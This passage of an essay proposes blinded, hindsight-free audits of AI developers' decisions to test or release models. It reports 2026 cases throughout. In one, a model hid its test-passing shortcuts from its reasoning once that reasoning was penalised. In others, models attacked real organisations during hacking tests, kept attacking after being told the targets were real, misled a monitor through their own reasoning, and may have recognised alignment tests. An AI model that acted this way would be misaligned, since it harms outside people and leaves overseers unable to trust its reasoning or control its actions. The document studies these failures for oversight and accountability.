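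Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company needs to protect its secrets, some of which would be dangerous if misused. But if the remaining staff are unsure which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, some will probably say less to evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Clear written permission to speak to named evaluators about named subjects would reduce that uncertainty.

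California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

### Is a model's written reasoning a record of its decisions?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning seems ideal as a decision record, because the model writes it before the outcome and it can be stored in full. As models do more of a company's work, reviewers will have to examine some decisions that models made. If a model deletes a database or switches off a safety check, a reviewer will naturally read its reasoning to find out why.

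*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting credit for a task without doing it properly, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the fault. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become much better behaved.

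The accident involved a single training run, so other models may respond differently to such a penalty. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But avoiding the penalty does not make the reasoning complete. The model was already leaving out some shortcuts when the figure was 11.2%.

If a model's written reasoning describes a plan to get around a safety check, that is good evidence that the model had the plan available when it acted. The absence of such a plan from the reasoning is weaker evidence that there was none, so a reviewer still needs to look at the commands the model ran and the files it changed. Apollo Research will examine part of this problem at OpenAI by testing whether the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine the company's controls would be detectable.

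The reviewer also needs to know how the developer trained the model. Google noticed that the penalty had reached the reasoning, so it could warn people. A developer that missed the same mistake could hand over complete, unaltered reasoning logs without knowing that its training had taught the model to leave things out.

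## How could an AI developer's past decision be reviewed without hindsight?

An outside reviewer with full access to a developer's files would still know which decisions ended badly. Procedures from medicine, law and forensic science could be combined into an audit that hides the outcomes until reviewers have given their verdicts. The design below is a proposal, and the evidence for its parts comes from those fields.

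### An audit of twelve decisions

Suppose a developer's log lists 200 decisions to test or release a model. An outside organiser picks three that led to an incident, such as a model destroying a customer's data, and nine that did not. The organiser chooses the nine from the full log so that the developer cannot select its best work, and looks for models and tests similar to those in the other three.

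The organiser limits each file to the results, messages and risk estimates that existed when someone approved the test or release, plus the version of the company's safety framework that applied that day. A second person, who does not know which decisions led to incidents, replaces names with labels such as "Model C" and "head of testing". Expectations of AI models change within months, so this person also adds a page on what specialists publicly knew at the time.

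Five reviewers read all twelve files separately, without learning how many decisions went wrong. They say whether each decision was acceptable, how likely serious harm was within six months, and what the team should have checked first. They also say whether they recognised the case. The organiser then reveals the outcomes and asks again whether each decision was acceptable. The results might look like this:

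| Decision | "Unacceptable" verdicts before the outcome | "Unacceptable" verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Let a contractor test a model's hacking skills (incident) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Release a coding agent (incident) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Give a new model wider access inside the company (incident) | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Nine other decisions (no incident) | 9 of 45 | 6 of 45 |

Most reviewers objected to the coding agent's release before they knew what followed, so the company could not dismiss that criticism as hindsight. But three reviewers changed their minds about the contractor's test after learning the outcome. As in the back-pain case, their first verdicts should stand unless they can point to something other than the incident, such as a warning in the file that they had overlooked. Good outcomes also made reviewers more lenient, and they dropped three of their nine criticisms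 of the other decisions.

These changes may understate the effect of knowing the outcome, since people may be reluctant to abandon a verdict they have already given. A second panel that knew the outcomes from the start would measure the effect better, but would double the cost.

### Why three incidents cannot validate the method

The audit would show how much the outcomes influenced these reviewers on these files. Even that result depends heavily on one case, the contractor's test. Critical verdicts on the three incident decisions rise from 7 to 12, and that test accounts for three of the five extra verdicts.

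Showing that the blinded verdicts are correct is harder still. Checking whether the panel criticised the decisions that led to incidents is unreliable, because sound decisions can lead to incidents too. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, 40 of the 70 that led to harm were careful. At those rates, there is a 19% chance that all three incidents followed careful decisions. A perfect panel would then criticise none of the three and appear to fail the check.

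A panel that picked three of the twelve decisions at random could also appear to succeed, because it would include at least two of the three that led to incidents about 13% of the time. At the same rates, even a perfect panel would need roughly 35 incidents and 100 other decisions to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

A more immediate problem is that reviewers may recognise the case. Few people are qualified to judge how a company tests its most advanced models, and most of them follow the news about incidents. A specialist who reads about a hacking test with an unexpected internet connection will think of Anthropic whatever name is on the file. The organiser could recruit people from other fields, such as those who test the safety of industrial control systems, but they may not know what was normal at an AI company. If reviewers recognise a case, reporting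 their verdicts separately is more honest than counting them as blinded.

| Part of the audit | Evidence from other fields | What remains a proposal for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the outcome | It changed verdicts on heart tracings, scans and short medical cases | That it also changes verdicts on long files about a release |
| Mixing in decisions without incidents | Researchers did this with tracings, scans and records of births | That decisions about different models are similar enough to mix |
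| Removing names | Blinded experts persuaded mock jurors, which does not show that they were more accurate | That a file without names still makes sense and hides the case |
| Comparing verdicts before and after | An early verdict survived in the record, but later information still changed people's minds | That the change is a fair measure of hindsight |

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first account. The company added to it in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and published a longer assessment in September. An outside reviewer could begin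 by sorting the three accounts like this:

| Subject | Known or believed before the tests | Learned later | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, did not know that the test machines were online | A review that began on 23 July found the connection | The messages in which each side described the set-up, and records of any checks |
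| Instructions | The prompt told the model it had no internet access but set no limits on where to search | Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept the model off the internet | Earlier drafts, and any objections to them |
| Monitoring | Staff generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests | Searches found four incidents involving seven runs | A list of which transcripts anyone had examined, and when |
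| The models' conduct | System cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour | The models explained away evidence that their targets were real | The date of each system card and each test |
| Approval | The accounts name no approver and give no estimate of the risk | Not applicable | The dated approval, its reasons, the rejected options and any dissent |

The dates matter because the "previous system cards" came before the company's August and September accounts, but not necessarily before the tests were approved. Someone who approved a test in April could not have taken a warning from a card published in June. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test and attacked another company. That disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, but it belongs only in the files for tests approved after that date.

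The fourth incident took place in January and the earliest of the other three in April, so the January transcript was available before the April tests. A reviewer has to ask whether a competent team would have read it. Anthropic found the other three incidents within a day of starting its review of about 141,000 runs, which suggests that a search was feasible. But by then the staff knew what to look for, and their search still missed the January case.

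The strongest criticism is that Anthropic did not check the test environment's internet connection. It had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and, according to its August account, had largely relied on the environment's configuration to contain the models. Checking that configuration would have taken little effort compared with the possible harm. None of these points depends on the break-ins having happened, but everyone who makes the criticism now knows about them, so whether Anthropic should have checked would be a good question for blinded reviewers.

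A decision about training is more finely balanced. Anthropic made two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, and trained only one on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic chose the version trained without them.

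In September Anthropic called this a mistake "stemming from imperfect information". In a later experiment, a version of the model trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. That result is a good reason to train the next model differently, but it does not make the original choice unreasonable. A reviewer would need the test results as they stood at the time to judge whether "slightly worse" was a fair description.

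The company's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it said Claude had believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's writing alone. A reviewer should keep both versions, because the July account shows how the same evidence looked before the later experiments.

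Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This access could fill many of the gaps in the table, but it would not remove hindsight, because METR's investigators know what happened.

### Rerunning the model with different facts

An investigator can restore the text an AI model had received up to a chosen moment, change a fact and let the model continue. The model has no information about what followed unless someone supplies it. Repeating this many times, with and without the change, shows whether the fact made a difference, whereas a pilot asked what would have happened if a warning had been clearer can only guess.

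The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident of its own. In late July 2026, it was testing models' hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. Its *Incident Report* says models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though the institute found no resulting harm. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

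Mythos 5 had often written that the people it targeted were simulated. If that belief explained its behaviour, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces older text with a summary of the model's work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the stranger was real and unconnected to the test, and reran the model from that point. Another program simulated the internet so that the reruns could not harm anyone.

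With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

The belief that its targets were simulated therefore does not adequately explain what Mythos 5 did. Reading its reasoning would not have established this, nor would asking it questions, because its answers did not match its actions.

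Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own incident. Hints that the internet was real did not change how often Mythos 5 acted outside the test, but an unambiguous statement in the latest output stopped it from continuing by the original route. The statement's placement may partly explain why it worked better than the institute's 16 additions. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

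Reruns have limits. They begin partway through a task, so a model may just be continuing what it had already started. Models may also notice that the internet is simulated, or suspect that someone is testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether these models were safer or only better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 voiced that suspicion in only 2% of runs.

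### What the reruns leave open about the staff

The evidence from the reruns came in October, three months after the institute's staff had let the test go ahead. A reviewer who treated the 60% figure as a risk the staff had accepted would be judging with hindsight. The figure shows that there was something to find, but it doesn't show that a competent team would have looked for it. The researchers designed their scenarios after the incident, when they knew which behaviour to provoke.

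A review of the staff's decision needs other evidence. UK AISI says it allowed internet access so that models could download tools, and that this was common practice. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This admission may well be right, but the institute published it a week after discovering the incident, and people who know the outcome can judge themselves too harshly. A reviewer would want to see the original risk judgment, its date and any suggestion that the institute should reconsider it.

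A reviewer could ask whether the institute should have paused its tests or restricted internet access after OpenAI published its warning on 21 July. The institute had four days to do so before the unsanctioned actions, which took place between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July but did not publish its findings until 30 July, so those findings belong in the file only if someone told the institute about them privately. The decision to start the test and the decision to continue it after 21 July need separate cut-off points.

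The staff who made the decision cannot make it again without knowing what happened next. The closest substitute is to give the file, as it stood at the time, to people in similar jobs who do not know about the incident, if any can be found.

### Could a language model be the uninformed reviewer?

In principle, a developer could keep a model that finished training before an incident and ask it to judge the frozen file, since that model cannot have read about the incident. An auditor could also easily test the model for hindsight bias by giving fresh copies of it the same file with different endings, or with none, and comparing their verdicts. To make a similar comparison with people, Fischhoff needed a separate group of students for each ending of the British-Gurkha war.

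Later information could still leak in. The developer may have updated the model after its stated training date, or connected it to a search engine. The auditor should switch off search and ask the model about other events from the weeks after the cut-off. Correct answers would suggest leakage, but wrong ones would not rule it out. The file can also reveal the outcome to the model, just as it can to a human reviewer.

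An old model reviewing a file from after its training may also mistake it for fiction and judge it less seriously. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems it reached as evidence that they were staged. Removing the dates from the file would help, but would also make it harder to tell what the decision makers could have known.

A model's review may also rely too heavily on the decision maker's own account. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions as a concern, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. It also caught the incident involving an internal research model, but probably only because that model had written about the harm it had caused.

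The monitor's task was to detect dangerous actions, which differs from judging whether people made a reasonable decision. Still, the experiment suggests, as a precaution, having one copy of the reviewing model read the file with the decision maker's explanation and another read it without. If the verdicts differ, a person should find out why.

Reviewers can also strip too much context from the evidence. Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. The copies were right more often, but they had not read the prompt stating that there was no internet access. A review based on what was known at the time has to include misleading information if the decision maker relied on it.

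For now, an old model seems most useful as an extra check, because it may be less capable than current models, may come from the company under review, and learned from text in which people routinely judge decisions by their results. The auditor should put more weight on differences between versions of a file than on any single score. Anthropic takes this approach with its own automated graders, because a badly calibrated grader can still make a fair comparison.

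### Objections to the audit

The audit would take a lot of reviewers' time. If each file took two days to read, five reviewers would need 120 working days between them to read twelve files. A company could start with three or four files, but reviewers could then spot an incident more easily, and the results would be even less conclusive.

Reviewers who work from a frozen file also cannot interview people or follow leads as ordinary investigators can. The organiser could let them request documents, provided that the documents predate the cut-off point and every reviewer receives them. A separate team that knows the outcome could conduct interviews and establish the facts, while the blinded panel judges whether the decision was acceptable.

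This division would fit how AI incident investigations have developed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators need full transcripts and knowledge of what happened to understand the agents' conduct, but to judge the people who approved a test, they need those people's messages and risk estimates, and a standard for what they should have checked.

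Anthropic describes its response as a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for improvements rather than someone to punish. This should make staff more willing to talk, but it does not prevent hindsight, because the precaution that would have stopped the last incident will always look like the most important one. Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour in its incidents, and concedes that other gaps in its testing probably remain. A blinded panel asked to list what the team should have checked might find some of them, because its members would not know which gap had led to an incident.

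Developers will also object that the files contain secrets. Removing every sensitive detail could leave too little to judge, so the reviewers would probably need confidential access. They could then publish a table showing which evidence they were and were not allowed to discuss, like the one in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A company that expects blame for any disaster has a strong reason to prevent one, which may be an argument for judging developers in hindsight. But blame based on results also lets a reckless company escape blame until something goes wrong. A regulator could make developers pay for whatever harm their models cause, and still have reviewers who don't know the outcome decide whether a developer was careless.

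Reviewers could avoid the problem of recognition entirely by giving their verdicts before anyone knows the outcome. A developer would send a random sample of files to outsiders on the day of each approval, and an independent archive would hold their verdicts. But a reviewer who thought a release was dangerous would have to warn the company at once, because keeping that verdict sealed to protect the experiment would be indefensible. If the company then cancelled the release, nobody would find out whether the warning had been right.
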